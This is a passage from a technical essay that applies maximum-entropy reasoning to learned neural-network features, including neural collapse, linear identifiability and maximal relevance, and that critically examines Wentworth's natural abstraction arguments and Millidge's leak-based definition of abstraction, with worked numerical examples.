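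Two experiments suggest that losing part of the error signal still matters. In the first, Godey and Artzi trained models with identical earlier layers and restricted the rank of the output layer to values from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed only a sixteenth of the training text to reach the rank-32 model's final loss. Part of that gap may arise because a rank-32 layer can also represent fewer distributions. The second experiment avoids this problem by using a language in which every text repeats a single token, which a model of width 2 can represent. When the vocabulary had 131,072 tokens, a model of width 576 failed to learn this language properly at any learning rate they tried. They also tried several ways of preserving more of the error signal without redesigning the output layer, but all of them slowed training.

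## What fixes the features when a network learns them

Errors passed back through the softmax layer train the rest of the network, so its features change along with the last layer's weights. In maximum-entropy terms, the network learns its own statistics. The training objective, a conditional form of minimax entropy, leaves much of the choice of statistics open.

### Joint training as conditional minimax entropy

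Let $L(W,h)$ be the cross-entropy of a network with features $h$ and last-layer weights $W$. For fixed features, the lowest cross-entropy equals the highest conditional entropy $H$ of the labels that the constraints allow. Training the features as well minimises that common value over $h$:

$$\min_h\min_W L(W,h)=\min_h\;\Big\{\max_{p\,\text{ matching }h}H(p)\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is the minimax entropy principle, applied to labels given inputs, and the entropy identity carries over. If $q(k\mid x)$ is the observed frequency of label $k$ for input $x$, then

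$$\frac1N\sum_i D\big(q(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)=H(p)-H(q).$$

Features that lower the entropy therefore bring the model closer to the training labels.

The equivalence is exact only when the last layer is at its optimum for the current features. Until then, the cross-entropy is higher than the entropy of the maximum-entropy model, and a training step can reduce the cross-entropy by improving only the last layer's weights. With weight decay, the optimal last layer maximises the entropy minus a penalty for missed constraints, and training the features minimises that maximum instead.

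In the searches for spelling patterns and textures, the candidate features came from lists that somebody had written. For a network, the candidates are all the functions that its earlier layers can compute, and training adjusts every feature slightly at each step instead of adding one feature at a time.

### Features that memorise the training data

Suppose a network learns to label a thousand photographs as cats or dogs. It could use a thousand features, each equal to 1 for one photograph and 0 for the rest. It could also use a single feature that measures ear shape, if that separates every cat from every dog. If every cat photograph came from the same website, a feature that detects the site's watermark would work too. With any of these choices, the training entropy goes to zero as the weights grow.

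The objective therefore does not favour ears over watermarks, or either over a list of the training photographs. The entropy can reach zero unless the same photograph appears twice with different labels, in which case no features can bring it below $H(q)$. In text, a short context such as "the" recurs with many different next words, but most long contexts occur only once and so have only one next word.

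Weight decay favours some features over others. Suppose each photograph's feature vector has length 1, and the correct label's score must exceed the other label's score by $m$. A single feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs needs weights of $\pm m/2$, whose squares add up to $m^2/2$. If each of $N$ photographs has its own feature, each needs its own pair of these weights, and the squares add up to $Nm^2/2$. For eight photographs and a decay of $\alpha=0.01$, the correct label gets a probability of 0.980 with the shared feature and 0.908 with the separate features.

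The penalty favours features that many examples share, but it doesn't distinguish ears from watermarks, because both can take the values $+1$ and $-1$. Which one the network learns depends on the earlier layers and how they train. A feature that the architecture can compute easily from its starting weights may reduce the loss before a better one has formed. More data can also determine which one is learned, since a few dogs with the watermark would make the watermark much less useful.

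### Neural collapse

In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which happens when image classifiers keep training after they already fit their training data. The last-layer features of all the images in a class move towards that class's average, and the class averages spread out until they have equal lengths and equal angles between them. The angles are 120 degrees with three classes and about 96 degrees with ten.

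*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) recounts how theorists explained the collapse with the unconstrained features model. This model assumes that a large network can produce any last-layer features, and so treats them as free parameters. With equally common classes and a penalty on both features and weights, the collapsed arrangement is optimal. The calculation doesn't involve the images, so the same arrangement would be optimal even if somebody shuffled the labels among them.

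Collapse also leaves maximum entropy with nothing to do. Let $\mu_j$ be the common feature vector of the $N_j$ training examples in class $j$, and let $C_{jk}$ be the number of those examples that the model expects to have label $k$. The constraints for class $k$, including the one from the bias, become

$$\sum_j C_{jk}\,\mu_j=N_k\,\mu_k,\qquad \sum_j C_{jk}=N_k.$$

Because the averages are the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in more dimensions), these equations have only one solution, in which $C_{kk}$ equals $N_k$ and every other $C_{jk}$ is zero. The only distribution that meets the constraints therefore gives every training example its recorded label with certainty, so maximising and minimising the entropy would produce the same answer.

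Using these features to show that "cat" is a natural category would be circular by concept, because the constraints restate the labels, and whoever labelled the photographs chose the category. A collapsed network that labels new photographs correctly has learned to recognise cats, but it would learn to recognise "animals photographed on a Tuesday" in the same way if the photographs contained any clue to the day. A researcher who wants to know which categories a network would form unprompted needs a task whose labels don't name them.

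### Language models keep the context

Next-word prediction may not be such a task, because its labels are tokens and a language model could in principle collapse all the contexts that precede the same token. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) found signs of this in hundreds of language models. Collapse increased with model size and training, and even among models of the same size, those with more collapse generalised better. According to *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, these models had trained for only a few epochs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and the analysis treated each context as having a single correct next token.

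Complete collapse would make a language model worse. Either *spring* or *autumn* could follow "The equinox falls in", but *spring* is much more likely after "Tulips bloom in". If the hidden states before *spring* were all identical, the model would have to give *autumn* the same probability in both contexts.

To measure how far 14 pretrained models are from collapse, Abrahao (2026, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*) grouped their hidden states by the next token, grouped the tokens into ten categories, and split the variance into three parts. Differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79–91% of the variance in 13 of the models and 69% in the other. Differences between tokens in the same category usually accounted for 4–13%, and differences between categories for 4–12%. Larger models were no closer to collapse. The share due to context was 82.5% in a Pythia model with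 70 million parameters and 88.5% in one with 6.9 billion.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Wu and Papyan, who used different measures and much simpler text. One common measure of collapse, the average cosine between vectors, is unreliable because it always equals $-1/(K-1)$ when $K$ vectors of equal length add up to zero. For example, four arrows in a plane at 0, 10, 180 and 190 degrees have an average cosine of $-1/3$, the same as the corners of a regular tetrahedron, even though they are arranged very differently. Abrahao withdraws some of his own earlier claims for this reason.

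He also proves, in the binary case, that the spread of the features within a category must be at least proportional to the information the context gives about which token in the category comes next. In all 16 comparisons, the spread of the token averages within a category rose with an estimate of this information, while the total variance did not. The estimate comes from a model's own predictions, so some relation to that model's features is expected, but one model's estimate also predicted the spread in another model.

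The same work shows how regularisation shapes the features. Let $\bar w_k$ be the average unembedding vector of the tokens in category $k$, which contains $|S_k|$ different tokens. The weight-decay penalty splits into

$$\sum_v\lVert w_v\rVert^2=\sum_k|S_k|\,\lVert\bar w_k\rVert^2+\sum_v\lVert w_v-\bar w_{k(v)}\rVert^2,$$

where $k(v)$ is the category of token $v$. A category of 200 verbs therefore pays ten times as much for the length of its average vector as a category of 20 pronouns, however often the pronouns occur. In all 14 models, larger categories lay closer to the centre of the feature space, although token frequency explains part of this pattern.

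The features a network learns also depend on when training stops. In Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The models' predictions improved throughout, so a researcher who looked only at the loss would have missed these reversals.

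### Equal predictions and linear maps

Two networks that make the same predictions may have different features. For example, if one network has features $h_1$ for colour and $h_2$ for shape, another could use $h_1+h_2$ and $h_1-h_2$, with its weights adjusted to give every class the same score. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that under certain conditions, if two models give the same probabilities for every input, their features are related by an invertible linear map.

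The proof compares two classes at a time. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is $(w_a-w_b)\cdot h(x)$, because the softmax denominator cancels. If the models agree on all probabilities, then

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot h(x)=(w'_a-w'_b)\cdot h'(x).$$

Suppose the features have $M$ dimensions. Take $M$ pairs of classes and put each pair's difference in weights into a column of the matrices $B$ and $B'$. Then $B^{\top}h(x)=B'^{\top}h'(x)$ for every $x$. If both matrices are invertible, $h'(x)=A\,h(x)$, with the same matrix $A$ for all inputs.

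The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least $M+1$ classes. A language model usually meets this requirement, with tens of thousands of tokens and a width in the thousands. An image classifier with 512 features and ten classes doesn't, because ten classes give only nine independent differences. Its predictions therefore determine nine combinations of features and leave the other 503 dimensions free.

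Real networks never agree exactly, so Roeder and colleagues measured how closely a linear map could align the features of separately trained models. In a simulation with two features and 18 classes, the alignment became almost perfect during training. For a network that learned to match patches of images, the alignment improved with more data and more hidden units. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more alike than three earlier ones. The four models make different predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but one would expect this result if it held approximately.

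The theorem limits what a researcher can learn by treating individual features as the constraints. A model that matches the averages of colour and shape also matches the averages of their sum and difference, and vice versa, so both lists of constraints define the same maximum-entropy distribution. Under the theorem's conditions, the predictions determine the space that the features span but not the axes within it. The predictions alone therefore can't show that feature 17 is a constraint the network has discovered. Penalising the lengths of the features and weights removes some of the freedom, because stretching an axis changes those lengths, but the axes can still be rotated without changing the penalty.

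### Recovering the factors behind the data

Agreement between two networks doesn't show that either has found the factors that produced the data, such as an animal's size or the direction of the light. Reizinger and colleagues (2024) address the harder question of whether a network has found these factors in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They call factors identifiable if a simple transformation relates the learned features to the true factors at the global optimum of training. Such results depend on assumptions about how the factors generate the data.

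Roeder and colleagues' theorem suggests how recovery is possible. Suppose the true label probabilities have softmax form in some factors $z(x)$:

$$q(k\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(v_k\cdot z(x)\big).$$

The process that generates the data then serves as the second model. If there are enough classes, a network of the right width that reproduces these probabilities for every input must have features $h(x)=A\,z(x)$.

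The result depends heavily on the assumption that the true distribution is exponential in the factors the analyst hopes to find. The factors must also affect the label probabilities. If every cat has the label "cat" with certainty, whatever its size, the labels carry no information about size among cats, and a collapsed network cannot recover it.

### Nearly equal predictions

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that networks with nearly equal predictions can have features that are far from linear maps of each other. For any positive divergence, they construct two models whose predictions differ by no more than that and whose features no linear map can match.

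Five labels on a circle are enough to show the construction. In the first model, the order around the circle is dog, wolf, fox, cat, lion. Each picture's feature vector has length 1 and points at its label, and each label's weight vector has length $\rho$. In the second model, the order is dog, fox, lion, wolf, cat, and each picture's feature vector still points at its label. No two labels that were neighbours in the first model are neighbours in the second, and the best linear map from one model's features to the other's explains none of the variation.

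| Length $\rho$ of the weight vectors | Probability of the correct label | Divergence between the models (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.331 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.00004 |

As the weights grow, the two models' predictions become almost identical, but their features don't change. Someone who analysed both models in the same way might conclude that the first treats dogs as similar to wolves and the second treats them as similar to cats.

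The evidence for these similarities is in the tiny probabilities of the wrong labels. With $\rho=20$, the probabilities the two models give "wolf" for a dog differ by a factor of about $e^{22}$. The divergence weights that difference by the probability of "wolf", about one in a million, so the difference adds almost nothing to it.

Memorising the training labels does little to constrain a network's features. Nielsen and colleagues show that if every training input has exactly one label, two models can both bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero and still have features that are far from linearly related. In practice, they found networks that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, but had substantially different features. Data in which the same input has several common answers should constrain the features better, because the model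 then has to get the ratios between the answers' probabilities right.

They also define a different distance between models, based on log-probabilities, for which closeness does guarantee similar features. If two models with $M$ features are within $\epsilon$ of each other, the dissimilarity of their features is at most $2M\epsilon$. With 4,096 features, the distance would have to be about 0.00001 to guarantee a dissimilarity below 0.1. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar features, so training may make networks agree more than the theorem guarantees.

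### Maximal relevance

Matteo Marsili, who with Gresele recovered statistics from groups of equally common states, also helped develop a principle for judging a whole set of learned features by their statistics alone. It starts from the number of bits needed to encode a state $s$, $E_s=-\log_2p(s)$, whose average is the entropy. The *relevance* is the entropy of these code lengths, $H[E]$, and measures how widely they vary.

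For a fair die, every face has the same code length, so the relevance is zero. For the loaded die that shows a six half the time, the code length is 1 bit for a six and 3.32 bits for any other face. Each code length occurs half the time, so the relevance is 1 bit. The principle of maximal relevance holds that, for a given average code length, the most informative representations have the greatest relevance. The number of states with a given code length then grows exponentially with that length.

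*Maximal Relevance and Optimal Learning Machines* (2019) predicts that the models with the highest relevance will fit a data set best if the data have a rich statistical structure. This condition could excuse any failure unless someone defines "rich" in advance. *Quantifying Relevance in Learning and Inference* reports that several kinds of network approach maximal relevance, but that networks trained on data without structure do not. The second finding suggests that the pattern comes from the data and not just from the training method. Gaussian learning machines are an exception, because their relevance does not change during training.

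### The hierarchical feature model

One distribution that satisfies the principle is the hierarchical feature model. A state is a list of $n$ features, each present (1) or absent (0), arranged from the broadest to the most detailed. Its level of detail $m_s$ is the position of the most detailed feature present, or zero if there are none. The model is

$$p(s)=\frac1Z\,e^{-g\,m_s},$$

which is a maximum-entropy distribution with one statistic, the level of detail. With three features and $g=\log2$, the probabilities are as follows.

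| Level of detail | States | Probability of each state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 010, 110 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 001, 101, 011, 111 | 0.05 |

This model assumes that the presence of a detailed feature gives no information about the broader ones, so all states with the same level of detail are equally probable. It also assumes that the average level of detail alone determines the distribution, which gives the exponential form. Maximal relevance can replace the second assumption. It requires the number of states to grow exponentially with their negative log-probability. Since the number of states doubles from each level to the next, the negative log-probability must rise linearly with the level.

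Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute abstraction*, offer a further argument. They ask what happens to a set of features when a network has to describe an ever wider range of data with limited capacity, and represent each widening by three steps:

1. Add a new, broadest feature, present half the time and independent of the others.
2. Move some probability to the state with no features, so that the entropy returns to its original value.
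3. Drop the most detailed feature.

Repeating these steps leads to the same distribution from any starting point. This distribution describes the $n$ broadest features of a hierarchical feature model with infinitely many features. It has been proposed as an "absolutely abstract" representation because it no longer depends on the data.

The result depends on how the second step restores the entropy. If the new feature were instead present less than half the time, at a frequency that kept the entropy constant, the second step would be unnecessary. A set of independent, equally rare features, which has no hierarchy, would then never change. The paper justifies its second step by a principle of parsimony in the use of features, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from widening the data.

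They tested the prediction on deep belief networks, which learn to generate data through a stack of layers. They began with handwritten digits as training data, then added letters, pictures of clothing and, in some runs, photographs. Deeper layers and broader data generally brought the features closer to the hierarchical model. At a fixed depth, though, broadening the data first brought the features closer to the model and then moved them away from it. The representation collapsed in one run when photographs were added, and in another test when training lasted ten times as long as usual.

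Autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, gave a cleaner result. With 12 features in the compressed layer, the distance from the predicted distribution fell with deeper networks and broader training data. For a network with six hidden layers trained on the broadest data, the ten most common states were also the ten most probable under the theory.

This agreement is less direct than it sounds because a network's features don't come ranked from broad to narrow. Before measuring the distance, Orientale Caputo and colleagues relabelled the most common state as the one with no features, then searched for the value of $g$ and the order of the features that fitted best. The search was greedy and did not try all of the roughly 479 million possible orders of twelve features, but it could still find some apparent hierarchy by chance. Running the same search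 on features with the same individual frequencies but no hierarchy would show how much of the agreement comes from the search itself.

As depth and breadth increased, the fitted values of $g$ also moved towards $\log2$, the value at which the predicted distribution becomes uniform. The paper points out that the autoencoders' features were still far from uniform, and the match among the most common states supports this. It also lists some limitations: the networks were small, the data covered a limited range, and static binary features are an oversimplification.

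Even a perfect match would not determine what the features represent. The hierarchical model specifies how often each combination of features occurs, while the network's other parameters determine what each combination looks like as an image. A network trained on plants and another trained on tools could have the same distribution over their features even if they had no concepts in common.

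## Maximum-entropy arguments about natural abstractions

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, complicated systems have small summaries, and many different minds and machines will learn to use the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, developed the idea. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, illustrate it with a spinning gear. Anyone can estimate the gear's speed from any small patch of it, but not the velocity of a single atom on the far side, so many observers are likely to keep track of the gear's speed.

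In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes abstractions as the information about a system that still reaches someone far away after noise has wiped out the rest. His example is a table of billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. At that rate, an uncertainty of a billionth of a radian grows to about a full radian in 30 collisions. But if the balls are perfectly elastic, their total energy never changes, so it remains predictable.

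The summary leaves most of the details uncertain, and that uncertainty still needs a description. Suppose a chair consists of 100 patches of wood, each with ten possible states. A general distribution over the chair's states needs about $10^{100}$ numbers. Wentworth hoped that maximum entropy would provide a shorter description.

### Sums of local terms

Wentworth set out the claim in May 2022 in *Maxent and Abstractions*. It starts from a causal model, a network in which each low-level variable $x_i$ depends directly on only a few others, its parents $x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}$. If $h$ is the abstraction, the low-level state should have the distribution

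$$p(x\mid h)=\frac{m(x)}{Z(h)}\exp\Big(\sum_k\lambda_k(h)\sum_i f_{ki}(x_i,x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})\Big).$$

The reference measure $m(x)$ is the causal model's distribution before anyone learns the abstraction $h$. Each statistic is a sum of local terms, each involving one variable and its parents. $h$ affects the distribution only through the multipliers. In a gas, for example, $h$ could be the temperature and the local terms could be the energies of the molecules.

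For a single value of $h$, the formula rules out no positive distribution, because every positive distribution has maximum-entropy form in some statistic. The claim becomes restrictive by requiring the same short list of local sums to work for every $h$. Sharing the list would also save a lot of space. If each patch of the chair has two parents, a local term needs $10^3$ numbers, so one statistic for the whole chair needs 100,000.

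Wentworth wrote that he had no fully satisfying general argument for the claim, but he offered two partial ones.

### Information passed through layers

One argument builds on Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. Successive layers of variables $M_1, M_2,\dots$ lie between a system $x$ and a distant observer, and all the information a layer carries about $x$ must come through the layer before it.

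1. What layer $n+1$ reveals about $x$ is a weighted average of what layer $n$ could have revealed:
$$p(x\mid M_{n+1})=\sum_{M_n}p(x\mid M_n)\,p(M_n\mid M_{n+1}).$$
2. Averaging distributions in this way cannot lower the entropy. (This holds on average over messages, although a particular message can become more definite.)
3. Averaging is a linear operation, so the quantities it can preserve have the form $\sum_x f(x)\,p(x\mid M_n)$. These are expected values.
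4. Everything else should keep spreading out, until the entropy is as high as the preserved expected values allow. The limiting distribution then has maximum-entropy form.

The third step bears on a question Wentworth raised on AXRP. He found it strange that maximum-entropy distributions in practice always come from constraints on expected values, when many other kinds of constraint are possible. If information passes through the world by mixing, expected values are the natural quantities for that process to preserve.

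Wentworth calls the argument hand-wavy and not a proper proof, though he reports checking the result by computer on small systems. He also concedes that a line of layers has no spatial arrangement, so the argument cannot show that the statistics are sums of local terms.

The last step has a further difficulty. Chan, Lang and Jenner formally proved the Telephone Theorem, which implies that $p(x\mid M_n)$ converges as $n$ grows. Once the distribution has stopped changing, so has the expected value of every function of $x$. Constraining all of those expected values returns the limiting distribution whatever its form, just as constraining the frequency of every face of a die returns the recorded frequencies.

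For example, suppose a witness watches a fair die. After a six the witness always writes "A", and after any other face the witness writes "A" a fifth of the time and "B" otherwise. A hundred clerks then copy the note without a mistake. Anyone who reads "A" should give a six a probability of 0.5 and each other face 0.1, the same as for the loaded die in earlier examples. The copying preserves the average number of spots given "A", which is 4.5, but constraining that average alone gives the wrong distribution. Constraining the probability of a six gives the right one, but only because of the particular errors the witness makes. With different errors, "A" could have implied any other distribution.

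The argument therefore works only if the layers keep mixing until only a few expected values remain, as happens through collisions in many gases. The Telephone Theorem does not guarantee this. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that none of the theorems shows that the remaining summary has few dimensions. Wentworth largely agreed, and said he had assumed it would have few dimensions because of intuitions from physics.

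### Short summaries of connected variables

Wentworth's other argument needs a stronger version of the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, which derives an exponential family from a short sufficient summary of independent draws. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, he extends it to variables that influence one another. Suppose that continuous variables $x_1,\dots,x_n$ form a causal network whose probabilities depend on a parameter $\theta$, and that $D$ numbers computed from $x$ are sufficient for $\theta$. Then

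$$p(x\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\Big(w(\theta)\cdot\sum_{i\notin E}g_i(x_i,x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})\Big)\prod_{i\notin E}p(x_i\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\theta_0)\prod_{i\in E}p(x_i\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\theta).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a fixed reference value, and $w$ and the $g_i$ have at most $D$ components. The variables in $E$ are exceptions and may depend on $\theta$ in any way.

The theorem has to allow exceptions. Suppose 999 of a thousand instruments are broken and give readings unrelated to $\theta$, while the last measures $\theta$ with a Cauchy-distributed error. The last reading is a single number that is a sufficient summary of all thousand readings, even though the Cauchy distributions are not an exponential family.

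When the variables are independent given $\theta$, there are at most $D$ exceptions. In a network, each exception can make nearby variables exceptions too. A variable's neighbours are its parents, its children and its children's other parents. If no variable has more than $k$ neighbours, there are fewer than $k^2D$ exceptions. Wentworth's example is a circuit of simple logic gates with $k=6$. With a million gates and a summary of ten numbers, fewer than 360 variables could deviate from the exponential form. But if one variable is connected to most of the network, nearly every variable can be an exception.

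The proof uses the log-likelihood ratio between $\theta$ and $\theta_0$, which is a sum with one local term for each variable. We can treat this ratio as a list with an entry for every possible $\theta$. If $D$ numbers determine the list, small changes in $x$ can move it in at most $D$ independent directions. We choose up to $D$ variables whose changes produce all of those directions. The directions depend only on the chosen variables and their neighbours, so holding these variables fixed also fixes the directions. Changes to any other variables can then move the list only in those directions, which gives the exponential form for every term except those that involve the chosen variables or their neighbours. Wentworth treats the underlying equation separately in *The Additive Summary Equation*, under assumptions he describes as mild.

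Symmetry can remove the exceptions. If the variables are independent and identically distributed and there are more than $D$ of them, at least one follows the exponential form. Swapping it with an exception leaves the distribution unchanged, so the exception must follow the form as well.

Real summaries are rarely exact, and Wentworth's expectation that a distribution with an approximately sufficient summary will be approximately exponential is true only in a limited sense. Suppose all thousand instruments work and have Cauchy errors. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $\theta$ is a single number, and it loses only about as much information as two or three readings contain. The family is still not exponential. It is nearly exponential in one statistic over the narrow range of $\theta$ that the readings leave plausible, but the right statistic changes with $\theta$. A nearly perfect summary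 therefore doesn't guarantee one short list of statistics that works for every value of an abstraction.

### Redrawing one variable at a time

The resampling argument starts from the idea that abstractions are information stored in many places at once.

1. Begin with a low-level state $x^0$. Pick one variable, redraw it from its distribution given all the others, and repeat many times. Statisticians call this Gibbs sampling.
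2. Information that only one variable holds disappears when that variable is redrawn. Redundant information, such as the speed of the gear, survives. Let $F(x^0)$ be everything that survives.
3. The final state $x$ then follows the reference measure $m(x)$, restricted to states with $F(x)=F(x^0)$.
4. Wentworth claims that this restricted distribution factors over the same sparse network as the causal model.
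5. If $F$ has few dimensions, the generalized theorem applies, with $x^0$ in the role of $\theta$. Apart from the exceptions, the result is the maximum-entropy form with sums of local terms.

The argument also derives its constraint rule, so it doesn't need to assume that a model should match a sample average. Resampling leaves each local sum unchanged, so the sum's expected value in the final state must equal its actual value in the starting state.

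Wentworth concedes that the exceptions remain and that he leaves them out "for convenience". He also concedes that it is unclear whether the abstractions that survive resampling are the same as those that survive a long chain of layers. He argues that the two sets are the same when conservation is perfect and distance is infinite, but he had no efficient way to compare them in large systems under realistic approximations.

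The third and fifth steps also conflict. If two starting states have different values of $F$, their restricted distributions share no states. The original theorem requires every member of the family to have the same support, and the generalized proof takes the logarithm of a ratio that is zero or undefined here. With finite multipliers, the exponential formula would give some probability to states with the wrong $F$. It can reach the restricted distribution only as a limit, as with a die whose average roll must be exactly six. Stopping the resampling early would avoid giving any state zero probability, but then $F$ would be only approximately conserved and the exact theorem would not apply.

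### The withdrawn proof

Chan, Lang and Jenner formalised and proved the generalized theorem, though some technical conditions still need clarifying. They also showed that it covers networks without arrows, where positive local factors replace the conditional probabilities. The theorem is not in dispute, but its link to abstraction still had to be established. Wentworth had mentioned a proof of that link in a 2022 update on his research plans.

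He later told the three authors that the proof was wrong. The error was in the claim that the resampled distribution keeps the network's sparse structure. He thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false, and he had no further evidence for it as stated.

That claim can fail. Suppose two independent switches are each on half the time, and a lamp lights only if both are on. A hundred photographs record whether the lamp is lit, so this information is highly redundant and survives resampling. If the lamp is dark, the switches are equally likely to be off–off, on–off or off–on, so each is on with probability 1/3. If they were still independent, both would be on with probability 1/9, but both can't be on when the lamp is dark. The switches are therefore dependent given that the lamp is dark, although the causal model has no connection between them.

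This breaks the fourth step of the resampling argument but not its conclusion. The distribution is still the reference measure with one local constraint, that the lamp is dark, and the formula gives it in the limit as a multiplier goes to infinity. The version of the theorem for networks without arrows doesn't repair the argument. It allows the states of the two switches and the lamp to share a factor, but it requires positive factors, and a dark lamp makes some states impossible. A valid proof would have to handle both these impossible states and the failure of the fourth step.

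### Two particles, described in two ways

Chan, Lang and Jenner raise a problem that would remain even with a valid proof. Whether information counts as redundant depends on how the system is divided into variables. In their example, two particles on a line are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each position reveals the sign of the other, so the sign is redundant. But one could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy disappears.

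Suppose that, with equal probability, both positions are uniform between 0 and 1 or both are uniform between −1 and 0. If we redraw one position while holding the other fixed, the new position must be on the same side of zero, so one bit of information survives any number of redraws. If we instead describe the same physical system by its centre of mass and the distance between the positions, and redraw the centre of mass while holding the distance fixed, the pair is equally likely to end up on either side, so the first redraw loses the bit.

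Wentworth replied that the local and causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it into variables. For instance, variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space would make no sense. People can still describe each patch in different ways, but he argued that this makes no difference if the resampling is allowed to redraw small groups of variables together.

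One of the critics answered that the centre of mass of many particles, together with each particle's distance from it, is a reasonable description that involves every particle at once. Many small local changes of description can add up to a large non-local one. The locality reply is more convincing for gears and gases than for data without a spatial arrangement. In many neural networks, each unit in a layer sends signals to every unit in the next, so physical distance doesn't single out the units as the right variables. Predictions alone don't single them out either, because they determine features only up to a linear map.

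### Natural latents

Since 2023, Wentworth's work has centred on natural latents. A natural latent is a summary that makes the parts of a system nearly independent and that someone could still recover if any one part were missing. This extends an earlier definition that Chan, Lang and Jenner discuss, in which an abstraction is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent.

Entropy doesn't appear in either condition, and together they don't imply the maximum-entropy form. The thousand instruments with Cauchy errors are a counterexample. Given the true position, the readings are independent, and losing any one of them barely affects the estimate of the position. The true position is therefore an approximate natural latent, even though the distributions of the readings don't form an exponential family.

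Citations also provide weak evidence that researchers dropped the form. As of March 2026, the forum mirror GreaterWrong listed twelve posts and comments that link to *Maxent and Abstractions*, the latest from May 2023, but later work could have used the form without linking to that post. The definition of natural latents, at least, doesn't need the form, and restoring it would require extra assumptions.

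### Abstractions for a set of queries

Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, uses maximum entropy differently. An abstraction $a$ is a small set of summaries for answering a given set of queries about a system. To find what the summaries imply, Millidge takes the maximum-entropy distribution $m(a)$ that agrees with them, then compares its answer to each query $Q$ with the true one:

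$$\mathcal L_Q=D\big(Q(p)\,\|\,Q(m(a))\big).$$

This divergence measures how much the abstraction "leaks", a term programmers use when hidden details affect the result. Millidge averages the leaks over several queries.

Suppose the system is the loaded die and the only summary is its average of 4.5 spots.

| Query | True probability of yes | Probability from the summary | Leak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
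| Is the face above 3? | 0.7 | 0.753 | 0.007 |
| Is the face odd? | 0.3 | 0.408 | 0.025 |
| Is the face a six? | 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.049 |

For a query about the exact face, the leak is 0.116 nats, which is the full divergence between the die and the model. Millidge shows that, for this query, minimising the leak is the same as maximum likelihood. If the summary were the frequency of six instead, the leak would be zero for every query about a single toss.

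Millidge's definition uses maximum entropy as a rule for filling in missing details. The real system doesn't have to follow this rule, because any mismatch that affects the answers to the queries appears as a leak. This makes the definition more modest than Wentworth's claim and much easier to defend.

Millidge also argues that useful abstractions should exist even if no one chooses the queries. Following Frank, he suggests that when many random processes combine, they destroy all but a few kinds of information, such as the variance. The result tends towards a maximum-entropy distribution, whose few parameters are the natural abstractions. He calls this an intuitive sketch. Like the argument from layers, it requires showing separately that the process preserves only those quantities.

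### The audit applied to abstractions

The five-question audit gives different results for the three uses of maximum entropy.

| Question | Successive layers | Resampling | Millidge's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The modeller chooses the variables | The modeller chooses the variables | The modeller chooses the variables |
| Reference measure | The causal model | The causal model | Uniform |
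| Statistics | Expected values that mixing preserves | Local sums that resampling preserves | Summaries that leak least |
| Values | From what the last layer reveals | From the starting state | From the system or a sample |
| Could it fail? | Only if the list must be short | Yes, if one list must serve every starting state | Yes, and the leak measures the failure |

Unlike the cat detector, Wentworth's arguments aren't circular by concept. He wants the statistics to come from the system's own dynamics, and a computer could resample a gear's atoms without any concept of a gear. The argument from layers would be circular by form if we allowed every preserved expected value as a constraint. It wouldn't be if the dynamics preserve only a short list of expected values, which an experimenter could check.

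Much of the prediction may come from the reference measure $m(x)$. Removing the constraints leaves the whole causal model, which already includes the fact that a gear's atoms move together. Wentworth suggests that including $m(x)$ shouldn't matter, because the expected value of $\log m(x)$ is preserved. But constraining that average is the $\log p$ construction again, so it brings the causal model back in as a statistic.

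The modeller also supplies the layers, or decides how many variables to redraw at once. If two variables are exact copies of each other, redrawing them one at a time preserves their shared value, but redrawing them together destroys it. The modeller therefore has to decide how many copies make information redundant enough to count as an abstraction.

The infinite limit is another choice, and it can remove abstractions that people use. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. If each layer passes on one bit with a 1% chance of error, an observer can guess the original bit correctly 91% of the time after 10 layers, but only 57% of the time after 100. In the limit, no information about the bit remains, so the theory would not count it as an abstraction even though it is still useful ten layers away. Wentworth accepted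 the criticism and later said that the finite case was harder than he expected.

Under Millidge's definition, the modeller chooses the queries and the number of summaries. He suggests using standard model-selection methods to compare different numbers of summaries. Choosing the queries is riskier, because a query such as "Is this a cat?" builds the concept of a cat into the abstraction. This is fine for an engineer who only wants good answers to that question, but the resulting abstraction can't be used to show that cats are a natural category.

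### What a sound theorem would give interpretability

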